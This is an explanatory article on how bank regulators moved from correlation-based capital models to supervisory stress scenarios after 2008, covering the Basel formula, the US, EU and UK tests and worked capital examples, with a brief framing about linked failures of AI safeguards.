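# Supervisory stress scenarios after 2008 and whether they suit linked AI failures

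## What did banks and supervisors rely on before 2008?

In a supervisory stress test, a regulator describes a severe but possible course of events (the stress scenario), such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates what each bank would lose in it. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have run these tests regularly since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and some of them use the results to set how much capital a bank must have. A scenario covers many losses at once, because a single recession causes losses on mortgages, credit cards and company loans.

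Linked failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. They may have a common cause, meaning one event or condition that makes several things fail at once, or one failure may cause another. Both banks and AI developers face this risk. Suppose an AI developer relies on three safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million, but a single flaw in how the developer tested the system could defeat all three. Stress scenarios are one possible way to assess this risk better, and the longest record of their use is in banking.

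Before 2008, banks and supervisors dealt with linked failures mainly by relying on a numerical estimate of how strongly separate losses move together. Confidence based on such an estimate can be called correlation-based assurance.

### What capital is for

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) describe capital as a form of funding that can absorb losses, and warn against picturing it as cash that the bank has set aside. A bank with £100 of loans, £92 of deposits and £8 of capital can lose £8 on the loans and still repay every depositor, but a £9 loss would leave it £1 short.

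The usual measure of this cushion today is the CET1 ratio, which divides a bank's common equity tier 1 capital by its risk-weighted assets. Common equity tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it takes losses first. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other holdings, each counted at more or less than its face value according to how risky it is. A bank with £6 of such capital and £60 of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 10%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and supervisors agree international standards, requires at least 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. Basel III introduced the ratio after the crisis, as the Mercatus Center notes in its account of the US rules. Basel II, the 2004 rulebook, set a minimum of 8% using a broader definition of capital.

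A bank that makes 1,000 loans, each with a 1% chance of default within the year, expects about ten defaults and charges enough interest to cover them. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) treats this expected loss as a cost of doing business and reserves capital for unexpected loss, the part above the average. If the 1,000 borrowers defaulted independently, unexpected loss would be small, with more than 21 defaults in fewer than one year in a thousand. Lenders fail because defaults cluster. In a recession, the same fall in demand can bankrupt many builders, so a bank that has lent to a thousand of them can face many defaults at once.

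### One factor behind every loan

Default correlation measures how much defaults cluster. It is zero when one borrower's default has no bearing on another's, and one when the two always default together or not at all. It is hard to observe for sound borrowers because two of them seldom default in the same year, so credit models use an underlying parameter, asset correlation, which sets how much borrowers' fortunes depend on one shared factor.

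The model that banks and supervisors built on came from Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician at the credit-modelling firm KMV, who had worked it out in technical notes from 1987 onwards. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, starts from a simple account of default: a borrower defaults if, when the loan falls due, its assets are worth less than its debts. He then splits the change in each borrower's asset value, put into standard units, into two parts:

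Xᵢ = √ρ · Y + √(1−ρ) · Zᵢ

Y is the common factor, which is the same for every borrower and can be thought of as the state of the economy. Zᵢ is borrower i's own luck. Y and all the Zᵢ are independent of each other and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The asset correlation ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 only a borrower's own luck matters, and as ρ approaches 1 the economy increasingly determines what happens to all the borrowers together.

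Once Y has taken a value, only luck separates the borrowers, and luck averages out in a large portfolio. The model therefore gives a definite default rate for each state of the economy. Michael Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, illustrates this with three states instead of a bell curve in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (2002). In his example, a borrower defaults with probability 2% in a bad economy, 1% in a neutral one and 0.4% in a good one. If those states have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, the borrower's overall default probability is 1.1%, but a bank that wants to survive the bad state has to plan for 2%.

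The Basel II formula does the same with a continuous range of states, and picks one so bad that a worse one comes along only once in a thousand years. The default rate in that year is:

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ)]

Here p is the borrower's average default probability over good and bad years, and ρ is the asset correlation. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore the threshold below which a borrower's assets must fall for it to default, and Φ⁻¹(0.999), about 3.09, is the severity of the bad year. (One can read the whole formula as a stress test with a single, nameless scenario.)

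For p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, the threshold Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The common shock adds √0.2 × 3.09, or 1.38, which brings the sum to −0.94. Dividing by √0.8 gives −1.06, and Φ(−1.06) is about 14.6%. This is the default rate in the bad year, compared with 1% on average, so our bank with 1,000 loans has about 146 defaults instead of ten.

The size of the loss then depends on ρ. The table is based on a constant p of 1% and the assumption that the bank loses half of every defaulted loan. The last column shows how far the loss exceeds the expected loss, and capital has to cover this excess.

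| Asset correlation ρ | Default rate in the bad year | Capital needed per £100 of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | £0 |
| 0.04 | 4.1% | £1.50 |
| 0.10 | 7.8% | £3.40 |
| 0.15 | 11.0% | £5.00 |
| 0.20 | 14.6% | £6.80 |
| 0.40 | 31.6% | £15.30 |

Vasicek's own figures are consistent with this. At p = 1% and ρ = 0.4, he puts the one-in-a-thousand loss at about 31.5%, which is 11.0 standard deviations of 2.77 percentage points above the mean. If losses followed a bell curve with the same spread, that loss would be only 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or less than 10%. A strong link between borrowers can also be hard to detect. Vasicek's standard deviation implies that two such borrowers default in the same year with a probability of roughly 0.09%, against 0.01% if they were independent. That is nearly nine times as often, but still so rare that a lender could watch a pair for a lifetime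 without seeing both default in the same year.

The Basel Committee chose a single factor so that the capital charge on a loan would depend only on that loan, not on the rest of the bank's portfolio, because most banks and supervisors could not have managed anything more complicated. Gordy proved that under value at risk, the measure of loss that banks used, such charges add up correctly only if no single loan makes up more than a tiny share of the portfolio and one common factor drives all the links between borrowers. With only one factor, the formula treats a property slump in one country and a collapse in the oil price as the same event. Gordy proposed a workable correction for portfolios with some large loans but none for the single-factor assumption, which he called "empirically untenable" in the same paper that justified its use.

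The basic model also left out the tendency of losses per default to rise with the number of defaults. Gordy points out that what a lender recovers from a failed property project depends on property prices, which are low when many other projects have failed. Basel II dealt with this by telling banks with the most advanced models to estimate their own loss rates for a downturn.

### Where the correlation numbers came from

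Under Basel II, a bank with approved models estimated p for its own borrowers, and the Committee prescribed ρ. For companies, ρ ranged from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, with up to four percentage points off for small firms. A large company with p = 1% had a ρ of about 19%. For residential mortgages ρ was 15%, and for revolving consumer credit, such as card debt, it was 4%.

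These figures were only partly measurements. The Basel Committee took the company figures from default records that supervisors in the G10 group of rich countries had collected, though it admitted that the evidence on firm size was not conclusive. It "reverse engineered" the household figures from historical loss data and from the capital that large international banks had calculated for themselves. To use the banks' calculations, it looked for the correlations that would make its own formula produce the same results. The supervisory rule was therefore based partly on the banks' own estimates.

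Better estimates of the correlation, ρ, were hard to get, and more loan records would not have helped much. *Dynamic Loan Losses Estimation and Implications* (2015) explains that one infers the correlation from how much a portfolio's default rate varies over time. Each year supplies one value of the common factor, however many loans the bank has made, so following ten million mortgages for twenty years yields only twenty observations of the economy. The very bad years matter most for estimating ρ, and the sample may contain one or none. A given decade has about a two-in-three chance of containing no one-in-25-year event. Gordy reports that in 1999 the Basel Committee looked at letting banks use their own credit models for regulatory capital, but found that nobody could validate the key parameters with the available data.

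Calm years can even mislead analysts about risk. When Y is at its middle value, zero, the model gives the default rate of a typical year. For borrowers whose long-run average default rate is 1%, the typical year's rate is about 0.7% if ρ is 0.1, and only 0.13% if ρ is 0.4. For a given long-run average, more tightly linked loans have fewer defaults in a typical year because more of the average comes from rare disasters. An analyst with a short, calm record will tend to conclude that the borrowers are safe and the links between them are weak, and may be wrong about both.

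The Committee said it asked for a one-in-a-thousand-year standard partly because of estimation error and model uncertainty. But the margin this provides depends on the assumed correlation. If a bank sets its capital for the thousand-year loss at ρ = 0.1 and the true value is 0.2, the formula implies that the capital runs out about once in 110 years, or about once in 38 years if the true value is 0.4.

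The choice also affects the CET1 ratio, because for banks that use the internal-ratings approach, the formula's output determines the risk weights and therefore the ratio's denominator. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the current rulebook on these formulas, still contained them in August 2026, with one amendment. Banks now multiply the correlation by 1.25 for loans to large financial institutions and to unregulated ones of any size.

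### Value at risk and the diversification benefit

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A one-year value at risk of £50 million at the 99.9% level means that a loss above £50 million should occur in one year out of a thousand. The measure spread after the stock market crash of October 1987. JP Morgan's chairman wanted a daily report, at 4:15, of how much the bank could lose if the next day went badly. The bank published its method in 1996, and regulators adopted the idea soon afterwards. Gordy, writing in 2002, describes value at risk as the most widely used basis for "economic capital", a bank's own estimate of the capital it needs. He also mentions a weakness, which is that it does not measure how far a loss could exceed the stated amount.

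Banks' internal models were more detailed than the Basel formula. Many had several common factors, for industries or countries, and so required less capital when loans were spread across them. Suppose a bank's mortgage arm and its corporate arm would each need £10 million of capital on its own. If their losses always moved together, the bank would need £20 million. If the correlation between their losses is 0.25, the standard rule for combining normally distributed risks gives the square root of 10² + 10² + 2 × 0.25 × 10 × 10, or £15.8 million. The £4.2 million difference is the diversification benefit.

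Diversification does reduce risk, and a lender with varied loans is safer than one that lends only to a thousand builders. But the capital saving depends directly on the estimated correlation between loans, and it shrinks to zero as that correlation approaches one.

### What officials concluded in 2009

Correlations between assets rose in the crisis. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, said in a February 2009 speech that in times of stress these correlations "invariably head towards one", so banks' earlier measures of risk across their balance sheets were probably far too low (Haldane 2009, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*). As evidence, he showed how much of the movement in shares, risky corporate bonds and commodities came from a single common component. That proportion had been unstable for years and jumped in the crisis.

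Haldane's explanation began with the data. Bankers had fitted their models to what he called the Golden Decade, roughly 1998 to 2007. The long-run standard deviation of British economic growth was about four times as high as in those years, and that of unemployment was five times as high. British supervisors required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year stress. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst outcome was a 1.4% fall in GDP, but in records going back to 1857, the average fall in such an event was 3.8%. When Haldane added the crisis to the sample for a set of large UK banks, their value at risk rose by almost 60% on average. When he measured each bank's risk assuming other banks were also in trouble, the median rose by around 40%. He used the banks' share prices, not their loan books, and offered many of his numbers as illustrations, so they are best read as showing the direction and rough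 size of the error.

The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (May 2009) drew on interviews, questionnaires and supervisors' knowledge of the banks. It similarly concluded that historical statistical relationships, such as correlations, "proved to be unreliable once actual events started to ...". The Committee attributed this partly to a long period of calm, as Haldane had, but it also described a problem that a longer record would not have fixed. Mortgage defaults lowered the price of securities built on mortgages; nobody could tell who held the losses; banks stopped lending to one another and hoarded cash; and investors sold whatever they still could, which spread the falls to assets that had no connection with housing. In such a chain, one failure causes the next, and the correlation measured afterwards results from how people reacted. Some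 banks had also insured their securities with specialist insurers, the monolines, which weakened at the same time as the securities they had insured.

Banks had also been running stress tests before the crisis, as Basel II required, and these failed too, so none of this shows that scenarios are better than correlations. A separate official test for the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also failed. According to the Basel Committee, the scenarios that banks labelled "severe" before the crisis typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. The scenarios were too mild and too short, and like the models, they underestimated how far different positions and markets would fall together. Those that replayed a past crisis could not capture the risks of products introduced since.

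Most banks also tested one business line or one type of risk at a time, so they could not see what a single event would do to the whole firm. The Committee gives the example of banks whose retail lenders were cutting back on US subprime mortgages while their traders stayed optimistic about securities made from the same loans. When risk managers proposed harsher scenarios, their boards often considered them implausible.

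Haldane had heard a cruder explanation some years earlier, when the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank supervisor, asked a group of firms why the stresses in their tests were so modest. One banker answered that nobody had any reason to run a severe test. If a shock that large came, the people in the room would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Haldane said that events had proved him right. When officials later asked banks to test a recession much like the one already under way, some replied that it would take months, because they ran the exercise once a year for the regulator. His plan for reform began by having the authorities set the scenario, partly because they should be less prone than the banks to forget disasters.

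## How did supervisors come to use stress scenarios after 2008?

In the same month as Haldane's speech, US authorities did much of what he was proposing. On 10 February 2009 the Treasury announced that supervisors would test the country's largest banks against one official scenario at the same time. The exercise, which became known as the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), covered 19 institutions that held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

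The government had already put capital into banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the rescue fund Congress created in October 2008, and had guaranteed much of their borrowing. Investors still could not tell which banks were solvent. Michael Barr was at the Treasury in 2009 and later became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he recalls that large banks often could not credibly say how much they stood to lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst.

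### The 2009 test

Barr picks out five elements of SCAP that have recurred in US tests since:

- a severe but plausible scenario
- models that turn the scenario into losses at each bank
- a figure for the capital each bank needs
- publication of the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results
- a judgement by supervisors on how well each bank plans its capital

Supervisors took a baseline scenario from professional forecasts and wrote a "more adverse" one. In the adverse scenario, GDP fell by 3.3% in 2009 and barely grew in 2010, house prices fell by another 22% in 2009, and unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. In *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests* (2010), Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, put the chance of each variable turning out worse than this at roughly 10 to 15%.

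Each bank estimated its own losses and income over the two years. Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan, questioned estimates that fell below it, and made independent estimates from data that the banks supplied in a standard format. A bank had to finish 2010 with tier 1 common capital, a forerunner of today's common equity tier 1, of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. Tarullo reports that many banks in the exercise could not quickly add up their exposures across different businesses.

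Supervisors dealt with linked losses by assuming that they would all happen at once. In *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* (2010), John Dugan, who supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, notes that over the previous two decades losses on commercial property loans had peaked in 1992 and losses on credit cards in 2002, when banks lost only 0.15% on commercial property. SCAP put every type of loan at its stress level for the same two years. The resulting loss rate on all loans was 9.1%, higher than in any two-year period since 1921, including the Great Depression, according to figures in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

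Supervisors made the test demanding by pairing unemployment of about 10% with loan losses worse than those of the 1930s, when unemployment reached 25%. Dugan considered this combination plausible, though perhaps near the limit. He also conceded that supervisors had not derived the loss rates directly from the economic scenario, and that a wide range of loss rates would have been consistent with it.

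Many observers called the scenario too mild when supervisors published it. Unemployment followed the adverse path closely, reaching 10% by the end of 2009, but house prices held up far better than the scenario assumed. The GAO found that the banks' loan losses in 2009 were 38% lower than half of the two-year estimate. This comparison is rough because losses do not arrive evenly over two years.

On 7 May 2009 supervisors announced that ten of the 19 institutions needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America. Nine of the ten met their targets by the November deadline without new public money. Of the capital they raised, the Federal Reserve (2009) counted $39 billion from newly issued securities, $23 billion from converting existing preferred shares into common shares, and $9 billion from selling businesses and assets. Conversion brings in no cash,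 but it puts the holders of those shares among the first to take losses. Citigroup closed its $5.5 billion gap entirely by conversion. The tenth institution, the car-loan company GMAC, could not raise enough and took $3.8 billion from a TARP programme for the car industry.

### Why confidence returned, and what the public money did

Dugan says that announcing the test made things worse at first, because investors had to wait almost three months for the results while the press speculated about which banks would survive and which the government might nationalise. Bank shares reached record lows in that period.

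Market confidence improved quickly after the results came out. US banks and savings institutions issued $63 billion of common shares in the second quarter of 2009, up from $0.2 billion in the first quarter and more than in the whole of 2008. The price of insuring bank debt against default also fell, although the GAO points out that many other factors were affecting markets at the time.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to isolate what investors had learned from the test. They calculated abnormal returns for the 18 tested institutions with listed shares over three days around each of four events. An abnormal return is the part of a share's price movement that its usual relationship with an index of financial shares would not predict. Neither the first announcement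 nor the publication of the method had much effect on the tested banks' shares.

Before the results were published, bank share prices reacted most clearly to the events of 23–25 February, when the Treasury set out the terms on which it would supply capital and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks later found to have a capital gap rose sharply, while shares in the others hardly moved. Investors had therefore largely worked out which banks were short of capital ten weeks before supervisors published the results.

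When the results appeared, shares in the banks with gaps rose again, perhaps because the $75 billion total was below the $100–200 billion that analysts had expected. After the economists adjusted for the gap investors had expected at each bank, banks with larger gaps had lower returns. The economists concluded that investors knew which banks had gaps but not how big the gaps were. This second finding is less secure than the first because it comes from 18 banks and the economists had to infer investors' expectations from how each bank's shares had moved in February.

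Their results also suggest that public support mattered greatly. Of the four events, the February statements produced the widest difference in share returns between the two groups of banks, although they contained no test results. The cost of insuring the debt of the banks with gaps also fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the others. Bondholders had little reason to care whether the Treasury's terms would dilute existing shareholders, so Peristiani and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to relief about nationalisation. The information in the test results mattered too, since their release brought a larger relative fall in that cost, of 0.59 percentage points.

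The officials involved agree that the backstop was important. Barr says it "played a big role", and Tarullo lists it as one of three reasons markets were reassured, along with the credibility of the results and many investors' earlier fears of something worse. In remarks published by his office, the OCC, Dugan said that disclosing each bank's results would have been "very risky" without a ready source of public capital. According to *Banking's Final Exam*, a book on stress testing, the Treasury had more than $200 billion of TARP money left, well over twice the gap that supervisors found.

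No bank drew on the fund that the Treasury had set up for the test, and the Treasury closed it in November 2009. The fund was still relevant because anyone who bought new bank shares in May knew that the government would supply whatever capital private investors did not. The Treasury had announced the test and the fund on the same day, so market prices cannot fully separate their effects. Most likely, the test gave investors a credible number, which was safe to publish because public money was available.

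### From emergency measure to annual requirement

Dugan did not want exercises like SCAP to become central to ordinary supervision. He thought a uniform scenario could not fit each bank's details, and he opposed routine publication of bad results. Tarullo was more favourable to disclosure. He accepted that it could unsettle markets when no public money backed the banks, but argued that frequent publication would make large surprises less likely and open supervisors' methods to criticism.

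US practice moved in Tarullo's direction. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the crisis, required regular stress tests of large banks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve ran its first Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), an annual review of large banks' capital planning. The Federal Reserve could block a bank's dividends and share buybacks if the bank's capital would fall too low under stress, or if its planning was poor. To judge whether capital would fall too low, it used the Dodd-Frank tests, whose results it first published in March 2013. It now estimated most losses with its own models, using data from the banks, whereas SCAP had started from the banks' own estimates.

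Investors still found stress test results informative after the crisis. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two Federal Reserve economists, studied how the prices of different assets moved when the results came out. They found that investors valued the results as evidence of banks' resilience as well as for what they implied about future dividends.

Banks complained that CCAR was unpredictable and separate from the ordinary capital rules. In 2020 the Federal Reserve responded with the stress capital buffer, which made a test that began as a way to inform investors part of the formula for a legal requirement. A bank's buffer equals the projected fall in its CET1 ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The bank must hold it on top of the basic 4.5%. At the same time, the Federal Reserve gave up its power to object to a capital plan on grounds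 of quality and moved that assessment into ordinary examinations.

Barr credits the tests with helping to raise large banks' common equity from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more, though part of the increase is due to Basel III, which raised the minimum over the same years. He came to see the 2020 change as partly a mistake. Once the test set a binding requirement, supervisors had less room to consider what was unusual about a particular bank. Banks also had a stronger legal case for seeing the models and scenarios in advance, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish both for comment and to average results over two years. Barr voted against this. He would separate the buffer from the test, set it by ordinary regulation, and leave supervisors free to change the scenarios as risks change.

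### Europe and the United Kingdom

European authorities had less success with their first tests. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, the EBA's predecessor, coordinated EU-wide exercises in 2009 and 2010. It worked closely with the European Central Bank and the European Commission on the second (ECB 2010). In July 2010 the authorities published each bank's results. According to the GAO, many market observers attributed that decision partly to the American example. Seven of the 91 banks fell short, by a combined €3.5 billion.

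That was tiny compared with the $75 billion required in the United States. Euromoney's *European banking stress test fails to reassure* argued that the size of the American demand had itself made SCAP credible. It added that US banks had raised their capital in a favourable market, as earnings rose and the scenario's recession looked less and less likely. Europe also lacked a common fund to recapitalise banks, so each government backed its own, and by 2010 investors had begun to doubt some of the governments. Because Europe had both a smaller capital demand and a weaker backstop, its case cannot show which mattered more.

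The EBA replaced the committee in January 2011 and ran its first test that year. It now runs one roughly every two years. The EBA writes the common method and publishes the results. The European Systemic Risk Board, set up after the crisis to watch for risks across the EU financial system, writes the adverse scenario. Banks calculate their own losses under the common method, and their supervisors check the figures.

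The EBA set pass marks in 2011 and 2014 but has set none since 2016, so a bank can no longer formally fail its test. The bank's supervisor (the European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks) treats the result as one input when judging how much capital the bank should hold above the minimum. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, calculates each bank's buffer directly from the test results.

British supervisors tested banks one after another during the crisis. In 2014 the Bank of England ran its first public test of the major UK banks together, and in 2015 it set out a regular programme. An annual scenario followed the financial cycle and informed both the buffers for individual banks and the countercyclical capital buffer. The countercyclical buffer is an extra requirement on all banks that the authorities can raise in good times and lower in bad ones. Every second year the Bank also ran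 an exploratory scenario on risks outside the cycle, such as climate change.

The pandemic interrupted this programme. In 2020 the Bank ran a reverse stress test to find how much worse the economy would have to become before banks lost as much capital as in the 2019 scenario. In 2024 it used its own models to examine two recessions, one with falling interest rates and one with rising rates, because a single scenario could not have covered both.

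In November 2024 the Bank of England announced that it would run its full test, renamed the Bank Capital Stress Test, every other year. It would run lighter exercises in between when they seemed useful, and exploratory scenarios on no fixed timetable. It justified the change by pointing to the banks' stronger position, as it had not asked a participating bank for a plan to raise more capital since 2016. The Bank still uses the test to help set capital buffers, but it puts more weight on what it can learn about particular weaknesses.

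### What happened to the correlation formulas

In law, these scenarios supplemented the correlation-based rules that had served so badly, rather than replacing them. Across the EU and the UK, banks with approved models still use the Basel formula, including its prescribed asset correlations, to calculate risk-weighted assets for much of their lending. Stress tests influence the CET1 ratio that a bank must meet, and the formula still helps determine the ratio's denominator.

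Regulators have also limited the formula by setting a floor. Under the final version of Basel III, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what simpler, fixed risk weights would give. The EU is phasing this floor in, and the UK is due to begin in January 2027. The Bank of England says its stress tests also exposed a problem with mortgage risk weights, which rose and fell with the economy, and informed policy changes to address it.

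US supervisors use both methods at once. Under the existing rules, the largest banks calculate risk-weighted assets twice, once with fixed weights and once with their own estimates and the Basel formula, and must meet the requirements under both. The stress capital buffer applies only to the first calculation, while the second has a fixed buffer of 2.5%. Most other US banks use only fixed weights, so they had no correlation formula for the stress tests to replace.

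In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dropping one of the two calculations, so that the largest banks would use a single approach. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, partly because two methods that assess risk differently provide a check on each other. His statement does not discuss the internal credit models that use the correlation formula. An earlier version of the proposal, from July 2023, would have ended the use of those models for capital requirements, and moving to a single approach could have the same effect.

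For trading books, the 2026 package would give banks' own models more influence over capital requirements. Basel III uses a standardised calculation as a floor under the capital that a bank's market-risk model produces. The proposal would remove that floor and make the standardised figure a ceiling, so a bank whose model underestimated how far prices move together could hold less capital. Barr put the combined effect of the package and the planned stress-test changes at a 4.8% cut in the largest banks' common equity requirements. All of this was still a proposal when he voted against it, and the largest banks must keep making both calculations until a final rule takes effect.

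## How does a stress test turn a scenario into a capital figure?

Federal Reserve staff put the scenario and detailed data from each bank into a set of models, which project the bank's losses and revenue quarter by quarter. Staff then adjust the bank's capital by the difference. The resulting fall in its CET1 ratio helps determine its stress capital buffer.

### From the scenario to losses and revenue

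A scenario is essentially a table of numbers. The OCC, which coordinates its scenarios with the Federal Reserve, gave a path for each of 28 variables over the 13 quarters from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2029. The Federal Reserve projects capital for only nine quarters, but the scenario covers four more because in the ninth quarter a bank must still set money aside for losses it expects over the following year.

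Some loan models need local figures as well as national ones. According to its *Proposed Changes to the Stress Test Modeling Framework*, the Federal Reserve turns the national path for house prices into a separate path for each state, using historical correlations between state and national prices.

For most loans, including mortgages, credit cards, car loans and loans to companies, the models project the probability that the borrower defaults in each quarter, the share of the debt that the bank would then lose, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point, according to the Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework*. Multiplying these gives the expected loss. If a bank has lent companies $10 billion, a 2% chance of default in a quarter and a 40% loss on each defaulted loan give an expected loss of $80 million for that quarter. A fall in house prices can increase both the number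 of mortgages that default and the loss on each one, a link that the basic Basel formula left out. For student loans, small-business loans and a few other types, the models instead estimate losses directly from how past losses moved with the economy.

Banks recognise losses before loans go bad. They keep an allowance, which is money already deducted from profits to cover expected losses, and the Federal Reserve assumes that it always covers the next four quarters. If a bank loses $5 billion in a quarter, and its expected losses for the coming year rise from $20 billion to $24 billion, it has to deduct $9 billion from that quarter's profits. This deduction, called a provision, reduces capital early in a recession, before most of the defaults happen.

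Banks with large trading books also face the global market shock, a set of sudden changes in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates and other market prices. The Federal Reserve applies these changes to the positions a bank held on one particular day and books the whole loss in the first quarter, since markets can fall at any point in a recession. Banks with large trading or custody businesses must also absorb the default of whichever counterparty would cost them most. (A counterparty is the other side of a financial contract.)

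Using a single day's positions makes the result depend partly on luck. In early October 2024, unusual behaviour by clients left some banks with positions that greatly reduced their trading losses in the 2025 test, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

Revenue offsets some of these losses. The Federal Reserve projects what each bank would earn from interest, fees and trading, and subtracts its running costs. Those costs include losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, which bank supervisors call operational-risk losses. Because the models use recent performance as a guide, a bank that has just had a profitable year gets a higher revenue projection for the recession.

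### One bank, quarter by quarter

A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion and CET1 capital of $120 billion, so its CET1 ratio starts at 12%. Over the first four quarters of the scenario, it loses $60 billion on loans and $12 billion on trading, and earns $45 billion in revenue after costs. The table shows one way these amounts could be spread across the quarters, in billions of dollars. The bank pays tax at 21%, the rate used in the Federal Reserve's test, and gets tax relief at the same rate on any loss.

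| Quarter | Revenue | Loan losses | Trading losses | Result after tax | CET1 capital | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 120.00 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 12 | −11.06 | 108.94 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 11 | 17 | 0 | −4.74 | 104.20 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 0 | −3.95 | 100.25 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 0 | −1.58 | 98.67 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 0 | +1.58 | 100.25 | 10.0% |

By the end of the fourth quarter the bank has lost $27 billion before tax (45 − 60 − 12), or $21.3 billion after tax relief. That leaves it with about $98.7 billion of capital and a ratio of about 9.9%. The ratio starts to recover in the fifth quarter, but the buffer depends on its lowest point, 2.1 percentage points below the start.

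The buffer also includes a year of planned dividends, here $6 billion or 0.6% of risk-weighted assets, which brings it to about 2.7%, slightly above the 2.5% floor. With the basic minimum of 4.5%, the bank needs a CET1 ratio of about 7.2%, or $72 billion of capital.

The example simplifies the real calculation in several ways:

- It treats loan losses and provisions as the same thing.
- It uses one figure for revenue, where the Federal Reserve models more than 20 kinds of income and expense.
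- It gives the bank full tax relief, although the capital rules limit how far a bank can count tax it hopes to save in later years.
- It ignores payments on preferred shares, changes in the value of the bank's bonds, and the surcharge that the very largest banks must meet.

Keeping risk-weighted assets constant is much less of a simplification, because the Federal Reserve's own projections barely change them.

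Until now, a single year's test has set the buffer. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging begins in 2028. If the invented bank's ratio had fallen by only 1.5 points in the previous year's test, the average fall would be 1.8 points. Adding dividends would give 2.4%, which is below the 2.5% floor, so the bank's buffer would be 2.5%.

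Under the new rules, the Federal Reserve will also test trading books against two global market shocks each year and count whichever causes a bank the larger loss, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report. It expects the reforms to halve the year-to-year swings in banks' capital requirements without changing the overall level much. Barr voted against the reforms, as he had at the proposal stage, and argued that they would significantly weaken the test.

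### Two ways to run the models

The Federal Reserve uses the same models for every bank, so two banks with identical loans get identical projected losses, and a bank cannot improve its result by submitting an optimistic forecast. But a common model can fit a particular bank badly. Morgan Stanley contested its 2025 result, and the Federal Reserve agreed to recalculate its buffer. The Federal Reserve (2026) then made two related changes to the models for all banks. It assumed smaller losses on certain loans that banks carry at market value, and it stopped treating governments with high credit ratings as counterparties that might default.

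In the EU, banks run their own models under common rules and supervisors check the results, a design that the EBA (2025) calls "constrained bottom-up". A bank usually knows its own loans better than any outsider, but it has an interest in a good result.

The rules are meant to limit how far a bank can act on that interest. The most important rule is the static balance sheet, which means a bank keeps the same size and mix of business for all three years of the test. When a loan matures, the bank must assume that a similar one replaces it. It cannot claim that it would have stopped lending to builders or sold its riskiest assets once the recession began. Capital raised after the starting date does not count. The Federal Reserve makes much the same assumption in its own projections.

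Assuming a static balance sheet makes banks easier to compare and tests whether they could keep lending through a recession. The assumption is less realistic in a crisis because it leaves out the lending cuts and hurried asset sales that spread losses in 2007–2009.

The EBA has also taken over some of the projections that banks used to make. Since 2023 it has used a central model to project each bank's fee income. In the adverse scenario, average fee income must be between 10% and 30% below its starting level. According to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide Stress Test Results* (2025), 42 of the 64 banks received the model's figure unchanged. The 30% limit reduced the projected fall for 20 others, and the 10% limit increased it for two.

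In 2025 the EBA did the same for net interest income, the difference between the interest a bank earns and the interest it pays. Banks now supply their starting figures, and fixed formulas calculate most of the rest, although banks still have some freedom over matters such as hedging. In earlier tests, the banks' own projections were often close to the limits set by the rules, which suggests that the banks' modelling added little. Running costs generally cannot fall below their 2024 level. Banks asked for 71 exceptions for one-off expenses, and the EBA granted 39.

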